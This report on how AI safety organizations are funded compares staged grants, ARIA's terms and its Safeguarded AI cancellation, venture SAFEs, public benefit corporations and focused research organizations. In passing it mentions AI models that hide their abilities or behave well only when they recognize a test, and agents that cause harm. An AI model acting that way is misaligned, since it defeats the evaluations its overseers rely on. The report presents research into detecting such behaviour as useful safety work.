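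Investors also find it hard to predict which companies will succeed. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe a successful venture firm whose partners scored each deal when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the companies' eventual performance was only 0.1, and nearly 60% of the firm's investments lost money. Philanthropic funders may be better or worse at predicting success.

Staging can also hurt a promising company, which may fail because money has become scarce by the time it needs its next round. Investors call this financing risk. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) models investors who expect this and respond by choosing less innovative firms. The investors could protect a firm by giving it more money at the start, but they would then lose the option to stop. This tradeoff is hardest for the most novel projects, because investors most want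 to be able to abandon those.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also discuss startups that first received venture money between 1984 and 2004. Those funded when money was plentiful were more likely to fail. But those that went public had higher valuations, and their patents were cited more often. Investors seem to take bigger gambles when they expect the next round to be easy to fund. If safety funders behave the same way, the organizations they first funded in 2026 should include more unusual projects and more failures, and a high failure rate wouldn't prove the funders had become careless.

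A funder could reassure founders by promising not to stop projects early. Other researchers have studied in experiments how this affects founders' willingness to explore. It could also change which projects the funder picks. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that an investor who has given up the option to stop will choose safer projects. But some founders avoid investors known for stopping early, so a funder with that reputation may never see their proposals.

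Staging can also favor some kinds of research over others. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) found that as early tests became cheaper, investors made more small investments that they were likely to abandon. A larger share of investment went to innovations whose prospects become clear quickly and cheaply, and a smaller share to complex technologies, whose early tests cost more and reveal less. A safety funder that relies on small first grants could unintentionally shift its field in the same direction.

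### A worked example

Suppose a safety project costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of producing a result the funder values at $12 million. Nobody can put an exact price on safety research, but a funder choosing between projects has to make some judgment of this kind.

If the funder pays for the whole project at once, it spends $2 million for a 20% chance of $12 million. That chance is worth $2.4 million, so the net value is $0.4 million.

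The funder could instead pay $0.5 million first and the other $1.5 million only if the team meets a milestone. Suppose that 80% of projects that would eventually succeed meet the milestone, and 25% of those that would eventually fail also meet it. The chance that a project meets the milestone and then succeeds is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. The chance that it meets the milestone and then fails is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. The funder therefore makes the second payment 36% of the time.

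On average, the funder spends $0.5 million plus 36% of $1.5 million, or $1.04 million. It gets a 16% chance of $12 million, worth $1.92 million. The net value is $0.88 million, more than double that of funding the whole project at once. The funder loses a fifth of the successes but saves almost half the money.

Staging is worth less if early evidence is poor. In slow research, perhaps only 40% of eventual successes would meet the milestone, because the important results come late, and the net value of staging falls to $0.04 million. The table also includes a milestone that most failing projects can meet by gaming it, and one that every project meets.

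| | Successes that pass | Failures that pass | Average spending | Average value of results | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund it all at once | | | $2.00M | $2.40M | $0.40M |
| Informative milestone | 80% | 25% | $1.04M | $1.92M | $0.88M |
| Slow research | 40% | 25% | $0.92M | $0.96M | $0.04M |
| Easily gamed milestone | 80% | 75% | $1.64M | $1.92M | $0.28M |
| Milestone everyone meets | 100% | 100% | $2.00M | $2.40M | $0.40M |

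If a quarter of the projects that will eventually fail still pass their milestone, funding in stages beats full funding upfront only when at least 57% of eventual successes pass too. A funder can't know this second percentage in advance, but it can ask researchers in the area how often good projects look bad after six months.

The low figure for slow research assumes that the funder always stops when a team misses the milestone. In slow research, a project that has missed it still has a 17% chance of success, because the milestone was a poor test. That chance is worth $2 million and finishing the project costs $1.5 million, so the funder should carry on. If it did, the net value would return to $0.4 million. With the informative milestone, a project that misses has only a 6% chance of success, so the funder should stop.

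Much of the harm comes from treating a weak milestone as a strict rule. A funder can avoid this by using its judgment, but founders then can't predict what it will decide. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) points out that a few investors make these decisions, and that their incentives and coordination problems affect what they choose. A program officer might likewise keep funding a favorite project for too long, or drop a good one because a colleague never liked it.

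The example also leaves out the drawbacks of staging for the team. Researchers may turn down a job with only a few months of assured pay, and founders have to spend time on reports. With the informative milestone, staging is worth $480,000 more than full funding, so it remains the better choice unless these drawbacks outweigh that amount.

### Which milestones to agree

Founders have the most control over milestones that specify work to be done, such as registering a charity, building a test or running an experiment on three language models by a certain date. A competent team will usually meet these whether or not its idea is any good, so they are close to the milestone in the table that everyone meets. They protect the funder from teams that never get started but don't help much in choosing between ideas.

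Milestones that require a published paper are riskier for the founders, because acceptance at a conference depends on its reviewers and its calendar. A careful experiment that finds no sign of models hiding their abilities may be as useful to a safety funder as one that finds such signs, but it will probably be harder to publish. A team whose next payment depends on publication therefore has a reason to choose the question most likely to produce a striking answer.

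Benchmark scores are easier to measure but easier to game, because a team can tune its method to the benchmark without making the method work better elsewhere. Scores may also rise simply because the underlying AI models have improved.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder, tried to address the second of these problems. In a June 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), it offered £18 million to one nonprofit that would develop AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Applicants had to suggest measures of progress and first test off-the-shelf tools on them. They also had to predict how their own work and general improvements in AI would each change those measures over two years. ARIA could then have compared the team's results with what would probably have happened anyway.

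The call also allowed changes of direction. ARIA encouraged applicants to list many lines of research, knowing they would drop most of them. Applicants would propose the first set of technical milestones and finalize them with ARIA at the start of the project. This helps new founders, who usually know better than the funder what they can finish in three months, though they could be tempted to propose easy targets.

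Milestones are harder to game when outsiders test the work. For its newer cybersecurity program, ARIA wants teams to build critical software and prove mathematically that it has certain security properties. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate partner tries to break each system, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA expects to support three to six of these teams with about £2.5–3.5 million each. A new group working on alignment theory couldn't easily copy this, because it may have nothing for a partner to attack after eight weeks.

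Resolution's conditions probably include hiring targets. Founders can't control who accepts their offers, but they can meet such targets by lowering their standards. A funder can reduce this temptation by paying for each good hire as it happens, instead of releasing a large sum when the team reaches ten people.

For many first grants, a good milestone would be to run a specific test by a set date and publish the result, whatever it is. The founders control whether the test happens, and the funder learns something about the idea. If no informative test is possible that early, the funder would do better to assess whether the team is working competently and judge the results later.

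### ARIA's right to stop

ARIA's published *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024) shows founders how much protection a milestone gives them. ARIA reviews each grant every three months against agreed outputs. It can then continue as planned, increase or cut the grant, redefine the outputs, require the team to fix problems or end the agreement. It must take into account what the team says during the review.

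Any change to the grant must be in writing and signed by both sides, but the team may not unreasonably refuse a change that ARIA requests. Either side can end the agreement at any time with 60 days' notice, so a team could meet every milestone and still lose its funding because ARIA had changed its priorities.

The £18 million grant would have covered 2026 and 2027, an average of £750,000 a month. On the standard terms, the new nonprofit could have been certain of only about two months' funding, or £1.5 million, at any time. Founders who relied on the grant to sign a two-year lease would have taken a considerable risk.

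If ARIA ends a grant by giving notice, it pays expenses that the team can't avoid or recover, up to the maximum value of the grant. The team has to itemize and prove these expenses. ARIA will pay the cost of ending someone's employment only if the team hired that person for the project, the funding letter names them, and the payment is a normal legal or contractual requirement. Founders therefore have a reason to get their staff named in the letter.

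They should also ask about unspent money, which they must return within 30 days of the date on the termination notice unless ARIA agrees otherwise. If the term is read literally, that deadline falls halfway through the 60-day notice period, when the team still has to pay salaries.

ARIA can agree to amend these terms, and it supervises some projects more lightly than others. Teams in its main programs report against agreed milestones throughout the year. ARIA designs its "opportunity seeds" to give researchers as much freedom as possible, and promises them a meeting at least once a quarter.

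### When the funder's priorities change

Nobody received the £18 million. ARIA stopped the selection close to the application deadline, as it explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025). David Dalrymple, who ran the program, thought ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the nonprofit was supposed to develop would soon exist without it. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping immediately.

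Cancelling was probably good for taxpayers, since it avoided wasting £18 million on work that AI companies were likely to do anyway. Doing it quickly also spared the applicants two more months of waiting. But much of the burden still fell on them. The call had been open for 14 weeks, and ARIA wanted proposals of 30 to 50 pages, including plans for the nonprofit's board, security and finances. It also required at least £3.6 million in outside commitments and preferred to see letters from people who had agreed to join.

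In an earlier phase, ARIA had funded up to five teams for three and a half months to develop full proposals. Others could also apply, but at their own expense. The outside donors had promised money only if ARIA made the award, so they would owe nothing if it didn't. A founder who had left a job to write a proposal could not easily get that job back.

Teams with signed agreements in another part of the program did better. When Dalrymple's colleague Nora Ammann later took over as program director, ARIA said the teams' contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same. Either side could presumably still have given notice, so the teams were relying on ARIA's continued interest in the work as well as on their contracts.

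How much a change of priorities hurts an organization depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | What the founders can count on | If the funder loses interest |
|---|---|---|
| Instalments that depend on results | The first instalment | They get the rest only if the agreement obliges the funder to pay |
| Instalments that depend on needs | The base sum | The same, for the conditional part |
| Uncommitted renewal | The whole first grant | They have until the grant ends to find another funder |
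| Early top-up | The whole first grant | They can't expand but keep their runway |
| Exit grant | The final grant | The funder has already decided, and they have time to adjust |
| ARIA's standard terms | 60 days' notice and unavoidable costs | They may have to stop within two months |

The funder is usually better placed than the founders to bear the risk that its priorities will change. It chooses when to change them, and it can spread the cost over many grants, while most new organizations have only one. Such changes also make staging less valuable. In the worked example, even the informative milestone is worse than paying for everything at once if the chance that the funder refuses the second payment for reasons unrelated to the project is above about 35%.

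Founders can ask for an agreement that obliges the funder to make the next payment if they meet the milestone, even if the funder's priorities have changed. A funder may reasonably refuse, since it could end up paying for work that no longer matters. It could offer a longer notice period instead. Three months would give founders time to apply to a fast funder, and six months would be enough for most slow ones. For the hypothetical organization, six months' notice would cost the funder $320,000 more than two months' notice, but only if the funder changed its mind.

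## How does a venture seed round differ from a philanthropic grant?

An investor in a seed round buys a stake in a company and profits only if that stake gains value. A founder who wants venture money for safety research therefore has to show that the work could also build a valuable business. The founders don't owe the investor a particular piece of research, and the investor usually can't take its money back if its priorities change.

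### How a SAFE works

Most startups need money before anyone can say what they are worth. A SAFE (simple agreement for future equity) lets them raise it now and set a valuation later. The investor receives shares when the company next sells shares at an agreed price, which is called a priced round. Y Combinator, a startup accelerator, introduced the SAFE in 2013. Y Combinator's *The SAFE* describes it as a short contract in which the valuation cap is usually the only term to negotiate. A SAFE isn't a loan, so it has no interest and no repayment date.

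The valuation cap is the highest company value at which the investor's money can convert into shares. Under a post-money cap, which counts all the money raised on SAFEs, the investor's share is the investment divided by the cap. In Y Combinator's *Quick Start Guide*, a founder who wants to sell 15% of her company for $1 million sets the cap at about $6.7 million.

The Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF), run by former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston, invests in companies that work on AI safety and security. The Effective Altruism website's listing, *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*, gives the fund's terms as $100,000 on a SAFE with a $10 million cap. McKay's *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* reports the same terms at the fund's launch. Granted AI lists the cap as post-money, which would give the fund 1% of the company, but Granted AI is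 only a directory, so this is worth confirming with the fund. If the cap were pre-money and the company raised $2 million on the same terms, the $100,000 would buy 0.83%.

The 1% figure also holds only if the cap applies. If the priced round valued the company at $5 million before the new money, the fund would convert at that lower price and get about 2%. At $20 million, it would still get 1%, which would cost a new investor $200,000. The priced round then dilutes everyone who already has a claim on the company. If new investors took 20%, the fund's 1% would shrink to 0.8%, and shares set aside for future staff would shrink it further.

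Some SAFEs have a most-favored-nation clause, which gives the investor the best terms the company offers on any later SAFE before the priced round. Nathoo's *The Y Combinator Deal* explains how Y Combinator uses one. It invests $125,000 for 7% of the company and another $375,000 on an uncapped SAFE with this clause. If the company then raises money at a $15 million cap, the $375,000 converts into 2.5%. If the company also accepts even a small investment at a $10 million cap, the $375,000 converts into 3.75%, and the founders lose an extra 1.25% of the company to Y Combinator.

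When a company shuts down, SAFE investors are entitled to their money back after creditors are paid and before founders and staff with ordinary shares receive anything. If the hypothetical organization had raised its $1.2 million on SAFEs and closed with $160,000 left after paying its debts, investors would get back about 13 cents on the dollar, and the founders wouldn't owe the rest. Coordinal Research, for instance, raised $125,000 on a SAFE and later closed.

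### What safety companies have raised

The table shows three early rounds. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) announced the round for Goodfire, which develops tools for interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported the funding of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures businesses against harm caused by AI agents. AIUC's founders include a former chief operating officer of METR. Asymmetric Security uses AI to investigate cyberattacks, according to SecurityWeek's *Asymmetric Security Emerges From Stealth With $4.2 Million in Funding*.

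| Company | Round | Date | Lead investor | Other investors include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | $7M seed | Announced August 2024 | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, Juniper Ventures |
| AIUC | $15M seed | June 2025 | Nat Friedman's NFDG | Emergence, Terrain, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann |
| Asymmetric Security | $4.2M pre-seed | After its founding in 2025 | Susa Ventures | Halcyon Ventures, Overlook Ventures |

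Juniper and Halcyon both look for companies that reduce risks from AI, but neither led the round it joined. The lead investor usually negotiates the terms, so Goodfire and Asymmetric also had to appeal to firms with no special interest in safety.

Seldon Labs, an accelerator for AI security and assurance startups, reports that companies in its first batch raised a combined total of more than $10 million. The batch included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs. Seldon gave the figure while raising money for itself, and it doesn't break the total down by company. Startups that fail to raise money rarely announce it, so announced sums don't show what a typical founder can expect.

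In 2024, venture capital offered more than philanthropy. Goodfire's seed round was more than four times Apollo Research's first grant, and it exceeded the $5 million maximum in Open Philanthropy's technical call a few months later. Project Tailwind has since closed much of this gap, with a seed band of $2 million to $20 million that covers all three rounds in the table. Tailwind's smallest pre-seed grant is also twice SAIF's $100,000, which would last the hypothetical founders only two months at their initial rate of spending. SAIF's money makes more sense as a way to reach a seed round, which the fund also helps companies close.

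The funding gap can reopen after the first round. Goodfire raised another $50 million less than a year after its founding (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*), then $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). Its three rounds, including the seed, total $207 million, more than Resolution's record grant.

None of these companies says how long its seed money should last. Y Combinator changed the SAFE in 2018 partly because startups had begun to use SAFEs for full seed rounds that could last several years. If both companies had planned for two years, Goodfire could have spent about $292,000 a month and AIUC about $625,000. The largest Tailwind seed grant, spread over three years, allows $556,000 a month.

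### Comparing the two routes

| | First grant | Seed round on SAFEs |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $200,000–$20M from Tailwind, often far less elsewhere | $100,000 from SAIF alone, $4.2M–$15M in the rounds above |
| Runway | Often agreed in advance, 9–36 months at Tailwind | Depends on how fast the company spends |
| Use of money | Often one project | Whatever the company decides |
| Control | The funder may have to approve changes | Little at first, often a board seat and vetoes after a priced round |
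| Reporting | Commonly a check-in every six months at Coefficient Giving | Informal at first, often a right to information after a priced round |
| Speed | A few days to more than five months | One meeting in AIUC's case |
| Equity for staff | None | Shares or options |
| What raises more money | Results that persuade a grantmaker | Customers, growth or a plausible route to them |

With a SAFE, the founders who changed projects in month four could have switched at once, without asking permission or returning money. They would still have had to explain the change to their next investors, who would have wanted to know whether the new product had a larger market.

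Investors can also decide quickly. Friedman told AIUC he wanted to invest after a 90-minute pitch, though Goldman reports that Friedman had been looking for an AI insurance startup for a couple of years. Y Combinator commits its money on the day it accepts a company and doesn't tie it to milestones. SAFEs let founders take each investor's money as soon as both sides sign. A team could hire its first researcher with $200,000 while it looked for the other $1 million, but it would soon run out of money if it never found the rest.

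A SAFE normally gives investors no board seat, so founders may feel little outside control in the first year. That can change with the priced round, when the company may need investors' consent for important decisions, so founders have reason to consider who might lead that round before they sign their first SAFE. Esben Kran, a co-founder of Seldon Labs, says the firm blocked a "predatory" investor who might have had a 40% chance of destroying one company's mission within two years. He doesn't explain how he reached that number.

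Some investors stay in much closer contact with founders than most grantmakers do. SAIF offers weekly office hours with Ralston to discuss the business, which a first-time founder may value more than the $100,000. But regular advice from someone who wants the company to find customers could influence its plans more than writing a grant report every six months would.

Equity gives a company an advantage in hiring. At Goodfire's latest reported valuation, 0.1% of the company was nominally worth $1.25 million. Shares in a new startup may become worthless, but they offer researchers some chance of the wealth they might gain at Anthropic.

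### Does venture money pull research toward products?

Critics of for-profit safety work worry that companies will do what sells instead of what prevents a catastrophe. Kat Woods, for example, writes in *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org* that "for-profits massively distort your incentives". She argues that customers usually want to solve their own immediate problems, and that extra money doesn't help an organization that is moving in the wrong direction.

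Defenders of venture funding reply that grants distort incentives too. *AI safety needs startups* argues that organizations can survive for years by persuading grantmakers and fellow researchers, without finding out whether anyone would use their work. Sales provide that feedback, but only about problems customers have today, and the worst risks may come from AI systems that nobody has built yet.

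The companies that raise money mostly sell things that businesses already want. AIUC's insurance could compensate a customer whose sales agent leaked personal data or whose finance assistant gave wrong tax information. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, argues that insurance also prevents harm, because a developer whose agent passes AIUC's audit could get cheaper cover. This could improve ordinary safety practices considerably, but it would help less with a catastrophe, since no insurer could pay for one and the developer might not survive to pay higher premiums.

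Silverman's *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI* reports that Safe Intelligence, a spinout from Imperial College London, raised £4.15 million for software that checks whether AI models perform reliably in unfamiliar conditions. SAIF has broader interests. In *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston puts information security first but also wants tools for alignment, interpretability, forecasting and early warning of new pathogens. All of these need customers, and he promises to help founders find them.

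These examples show which companies investors choose, but they aren't good evidence that investment changes what a company does. AIUC, for example, was already selling insurance when it met Friedman. To show that investment has this effect, someone would have to follow the same organization before and after it took the money.

Kran says that Seldon Labs, an accelerator, supported companies through "pivots into more viable business models to support their mission", and counts this as part of its impact. Seldon also lists companies drifting away from safety-critical problems as one of the most likely ways its program could fail. It has little reason to exaggerate this danger to its own donors, so its warning deserves some weight.

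A company can drift away from its research through decisions that each make sense at the time. A researcher builds a prototype to bring in money, and it sells. She hires people to support the customers, who then ask for features. Within a year most of the staff may work on the product, and returning to the original research would mean laying people off. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* discusses how easily companies can rationalize this kind of drift and cites a worry from Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive.

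Goodfire is the best counterexample so far. It told seed investors in 2024 that it would help developers debug AI models. After its $150 million round, it said it was still investing in basic interpretability research, and in June 2026 it published work on detecting when a model recognizes that it is being tested. This matters for safety because a model that can recognize a test might behave well only during tests.

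But Goodfire's commercial work has spread well beyond safety. It works with the Mayo Clinic, and it studied another company's biological model to find possible new markers of Alzheimer's disease. Here, commercial incentives led the company toward medicine, where customers can pay for a better understanding of models, rather than toward security. Goodfire doesn't publish how it divides its budget, so outsiders can't tell whether its safety research is growing as fast as the company.

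Large AI companies have a longer record than seed-stage startups, though the two are very different. Hilton, a researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that he was "relatively well-insulated" from commercial work, but he thought this would probably be harder now. His experience suggests that a company can protect research for years, but that the protection may weaken once the product becomes important. A startup with two years of funding has less room to protect its research from commercial work.

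In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston doesn't expect companies to solve everything and accepts that some challenges need public investment and sustained research on alignment and governance.

Philanthropic funders also decide which research happens. EA Funds expects its new Transformative AI Fund to make only a few grants on digital sentience, and the fund will support work on biosecurity and nuclear weapons only where they involve AI. The fund promises to be fast and tolerant of failure, but it started with only about $1 million. Coefficient Giving's preferences matter far more, because a founder whose theory it doubts has few other funders to approach.

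A company can approach many more investors than grantmakers, but nearly all of the investors will ask who is going to buy the product. Someone studying an abstract problem in alignment theory probably has a better chance with a dozen skeptical grantmakers. A seed round looks much less risky for a team that builds monitoring software for AI agents, because customers and safety researchers both want the software to catch bad behavior.

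*The case for AGI safety products*, which Apollo published when it announced it was becoming a company, argues that some tools can both make AI safer and earn a profit. The argument covers AI systems that can automate safety research projects, such as one that would take a human expert six months. The paper makes this claim less confidently for AI that far exceeds human abilities, which worries many safety researchers most.

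### Mixing grants and investment

An alternative to a charity or an ordinary company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public benefit. A PBC can sell shares, and some philanthropic funders will give it grants.

Coefficient Giving is happy to consider funding a public benefit corporation if that structure would likely make the organization more effective, but it doesn't expect to fund other kinds of company. The work must have a charitable purpose and clearly fit Coefficient's mission. Coefficient can forward the best company proposals it turns down to investors who care about safety, but only with the founders' consent.

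A grant lets founders keep more of their company. If the hypothetical organization were a PBC and raised all $1.2 million on SAFEs with a $10 million post-money cap, it would sell 12%. If a grant covered $600,000 of that, it would sell only 6%. The grant would also benefit the shareholders, including the founders, so a funder has good reason to pay only for work with a clear public benefit, such as open research that the company couldn't sell.

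Seldon Labs, itself a public benefit corporation, received a $53,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and also sought investment on a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity) through Manifund, which acted as fiscal sponsor. Any return goes into the backer's Manifund balance. This suits someone who has already decided to give the money away and would like to give it again if the company does well.

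New founders are sometimes undecided between a nonprofit and a for-profit form. In Catalyze Impact's 2024/25 program, at least three of the eleven organizations were companies, and three others listed themselves as nonprofits or probable nonprofits but were open to a for-profit form. One public benefit corporation, which planned to automate safety research, sought $400,000 in donations or investments. Catalyze Impact runs separate networks for donors and investors. It presents both donating and investing as ways to improve AI safety, but it also tells investors that the companies serve growing markets.

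Some funders make both grants and investments. Mike McCormick, the chief executive of Halcyon Futures, has worked on grants, investments and new projects since 2022, according to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*. Founders who haven't chosen a legal form could start with a funder like this, because it has less reason to push them toward a particular one.

A nonprofit can also own or control a company. OpenAI, the most famous example, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit business in 2019, which is now a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit still controls it, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. Critics cite OpenAI as a warning because many of its safety researchers left in 2024, and some complained that safety had become a lower priority. So a nonprofit's legal control may not be enough to protect research. Running two organizations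 and keeping their money separate would also be a lot of work for two founders.

Other groups start as nonprofits and convert later. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it would leave its fiscal sponsor and become a public benefit corporation because demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly. It set up a separate team to build products, beginning with software that monitors AI agents, and promised to also spend more on research and governance. *Apollo Update May 2026* describes continuing policy work on loss of control and on AI companies' internal use of their models. That is encouraging, but four months is too short to rule out mission drift.

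When a nonprofit converts to a for-profit company, its charitable assets have to stay in charitable use. Apollo hired an outside firm to value its intellectual property and paid the nonprofit the market price, according to Luthien, which studied Apollo's approach while planning its own conversion. A new group would still need lawyers, but it might pay much less if it has little besides some code and a good reputation.

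Luthien, which began on a philanthropic seed grant, has tried to protect its mission through its voting rules. Its founders' shares carry seven votes each, so if all other shares carry one, the founders keep a majority of votes as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. This protects the mission from investors, but not from founders who change their minds. The charter also provides for a director chosen by an independent guardian of the mission. The founders have put off that appointment without setting a deadline, so for now the mission depends mainly on their promises.

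Converting a company into a nonprofit is likely to be harder than the reverse. The company's investors hold SAFEs or shares that give them a chance at profit, and they would have to give that up or be bought out. A team that is unsure whether its work will sell can keep more options open by taking a grant first.

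## What does fixed-term block funding offer that a seed grant does not?

Block funding gives an organization several years of money at once, so it can attempt work that would outlast a seed grant. A new team can get it by becoming a focused research organization (FRO), a nonprofit funded for a fixed number of years to solve one research or engineering problem. Most FROs work in the natural sciences, so AI safety founders have little direct experience to learn from.

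### How a focused research organization works

Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded the nonprofit Convergent Research in 2021 to start FROs. *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, which they and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2022, argues that universities, investors and government laboratories all neglect certain mid-sized projects. The article's opening, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, proposes budgets of $20 million to $100 million over about five years. The goals could be as specific as improving a measurement system's resolution tenfold.

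Convergent's own projects have been at the smaller end. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, by Marblestone and Gamick, describes teams of 10 to 30 full-time staff with $20 million to $50 million for three to seven years. Five years is typical, according to UIDP's *Focused Research Organizations* (2025), a summary for universities and companies that do research together.

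An FRO with $40 million for five years can spend about $667,000 a month. The largest Tailwind seed grant, $20 million over three years, allows $556,000 a month and meets Marblestone and Gamick's minimum for an FRO. So a typical FRO mainly has more time than a very well-funded seed organization and doesn't spend much faster.

That time matters most at renewal. If a funder takes six months to decide and both organizations keep a two-month reserve, the hypothetical $1.2 million team must apply after 7.3 months, while a five-year FRO can wait until month 52. The FRO could spend two years on an approach that fails, try another for two years, and still have results to show before it must apply.

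Convergent initially modeled many of its milestones on those of DARPA, the US military's research agency, which writes numerical targets into its contracts. This worked badly because teams couldn't predict the right targets years ahead. The usual milestones for startups, such as more users or another funding round, didn't suit basic research tools either. Marblestone and Gamick now recommend a fixed overall aim and short-term goals that the team revises several times a year. They also recommend a few go/no-go points, at which the team checks whether the project still makes sense and may end it early.

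For example, a team that wanted to build hardware that checks what an AI chip has been used for might spend its first year on a cheap prototype. If outside experts could always fool the prototype, the team could stop before hiring 20 engineers.

Convergent sits on its FROs' boards, deals with funders on their behalf and helps them argue for changes of direction. An ordinary seed grantee has to deal with funders and argue for such changes alone. The arrangement also lets people who know the project well recommend stopping it, though they may find that harder than a distant funder would.

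Each FRO has to plan from the start for what happens to its work after the money ends. A permanent foundation, a government body or a company might take it over. For instance, a safety group that built a public set of tests for AI models could try to persuade a government institute to maintain them.

### What FROs have achieved

Convergent Research has raised almost $400 million from more than 30 funders for almost a dozen FROs, according to its *About us* page. That is roughly $35 million each, if none of it pays for Convergent's own work. The funders include Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so two of the main AI safety funders already have some experience with the model.

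The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* credits FROs with the largest map yet of how drugs interact with their targets in the body, a global atlas for an ocean-based method of removing carbon dioxide, and a 27-fold reduction in the cost of proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins.

These products are useful. Marblestone and Gamick say that one of their FROs found methods to analyze nearly 30 times as many protein samples in parallel. If the claim of a 27-fold saving refers to this advance, it may not apply to the cost of a whole study, because a laboratory still has to collect and prepare every sample.

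Marblestone and Gamick's most relevant example for AI is Lean, a programming language for writing and checking mathematical proofs. They identified it early as a tool that could help mathematicians trust each other's work. It has since become important for AI systems that prove theorems, and such systems might eventually help prove that software is secure. Lean existed before Convergent took an interest, though, so its success can't all be attributed to the FRO model.

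The people praising these results either run FROs or want more of them. The Federation of American Scientists supports government spending on similar laboratories, but its essay describes Pierre Azoulay of MIT as skeptical that government funding is the right way to expand independent laboratories. It also mentions other critics, who worry that such laboratories will take money from universities or escape public scrutiny.

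A list of products can't show whether FROs achieve more than other groups would with the same money. A better evaluation would compare them with strong proposals that narrowly missed funding, and check several years later how many outside researchers use the results. It would be early to do this now, because Marblestone and Gamick define true success as a large change across a whole field, and their first FROs were only beginning to reach the end of their terms in 2025.

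### Public programs in the UK and the US

In the UK, ARIA and Convergent invited FRO proposals in areas ARIA already supports, including mathematics for safe AI. They received nearly 100 applications and chose five teams for a six-month residency, where experienced founders helped them develop their plans. Convergent Research's *Call for Focused Research Organizations* said it expected to fund one or two of the teams in early 2026.

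Two organisations launched in April. Meridial, which is building a microscope to track connections in living brains, got £14 million, and Echo Labs, which is developing ways to forecast changes in ecosystems, got £7 million (ARIA, *Designing organisations for unsolved problems*, 2026). Convergent Research (2026) calls both awards "initial", so more money may follow.

ARIA's award register (2026) lists an FRO grant to Convergent of £15.4 million over 36 months. This is probably Meridial's grant, and the extra 10% may pay for Convergent's support. The register also lists £186,017 over six months for Timaeus under the Safeguarded AI program. The FRO grant lasts six times as long, though Timaeus's was for a particular project and the group has other funders.

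An AI safety team came close to becoming an FRO through this program. Convergent Research's *UK FRO Residency Symposium* lists "Hardware for trustworthy AI" among the five teams' topics for a pitch day in December 2025. Marblestone and Gamick describe a residency project on "hardware-enabled governance systems for AI", presumably the same one. The team wasn't one of the two that launched in April. Convergent still seems interested in the area, since it is also considering FROs that would help control AI systems.

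The US program is much larger but less settled. The National Science Foundation proposed it as Tech Labs in December 2025, renamed it X-Labs, and in May 2026 announced up to $1.5 billion for it over ten years. According to the American Institute of Physics, the name comes from a proposal by Caleb Watney, then at the Institute for Progress think tank, to give 25 laboratories $10 million to $50 million each per year for seven years. Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, has since hired Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, so it now employs an advocate of long block grants.

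NSF's version commits much less at the start. In Phase 0, a team gets up to $1.5 million for 9 to 12 months to plan its organization and refine its idea, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF Opens X-Labs AI for Physical Systems Proposal Call*. NSF then decides which teams enter Phase 1, which lasts 24 to 36 months and offers up to $50 million a year. The most successful teams may get a further phase.

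Phase 0 is about the size and length of a Tailwind pre-seed grant. A team selected for Phase 0 gets a planning grant and a chance at block funding, but NSF warns that only the most promising teams will advance. NSF also ties payments to documented progress, so a new nonprofit without savings should find out how it would cover salaries until the first payment arrives. Teams that advance keep control over their staff, partnerships and intellectual property, according to ExecutiveGov.

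Phase 1 would cost $20 million for a laboratory funded at the lowest rate, $10 million a year, for two years, and $150 million for one funded at the highest rate for three years. If NSF spent its entire $1.5 billion on Phase 1, it could therefore fund 10 to 75 laboratories through that phase.

NSF expected to choose teams in the first half of 2026, but Phase 0 is now due to start in December. In July, R&D World's *NSF’s $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* reported that NSF hadn't written the criteria for entering Phase 1. NSF says it wants to negotiate terms with each team. That could help an unusual organization, but founders would have to start work without knowing how NSF will judge them.

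In September, NSF added the last three topics to its 2026 list, including AI for physical systems, which covers robots, sensors and similar machines. Proposals for that topic are due on January 7, 2027. It excludes purely theoretical ideas, so a group that makes robots behave safely might fit, but one working on alignment theory would not.

### Which safety problems fit

Marblestone and Gamick think most science doesn't need FROs. They look for tools or data that many researchers would use, that a coordinated team could build in a few years, and that no existing kind of organization is well placed to produce. They estimate there may be 100 to 200 such gaps across science.

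Some AI safety problems seem to meet these conditions. Verification hardware needs chip designers, security experts and software engineers to work together, and a company might have to keep its design secret to make a profit. A shared dataset of AI agents misbehaving might also meet them, especially if competing AI companies would give their records to a neutral nonprofit but not to each other.

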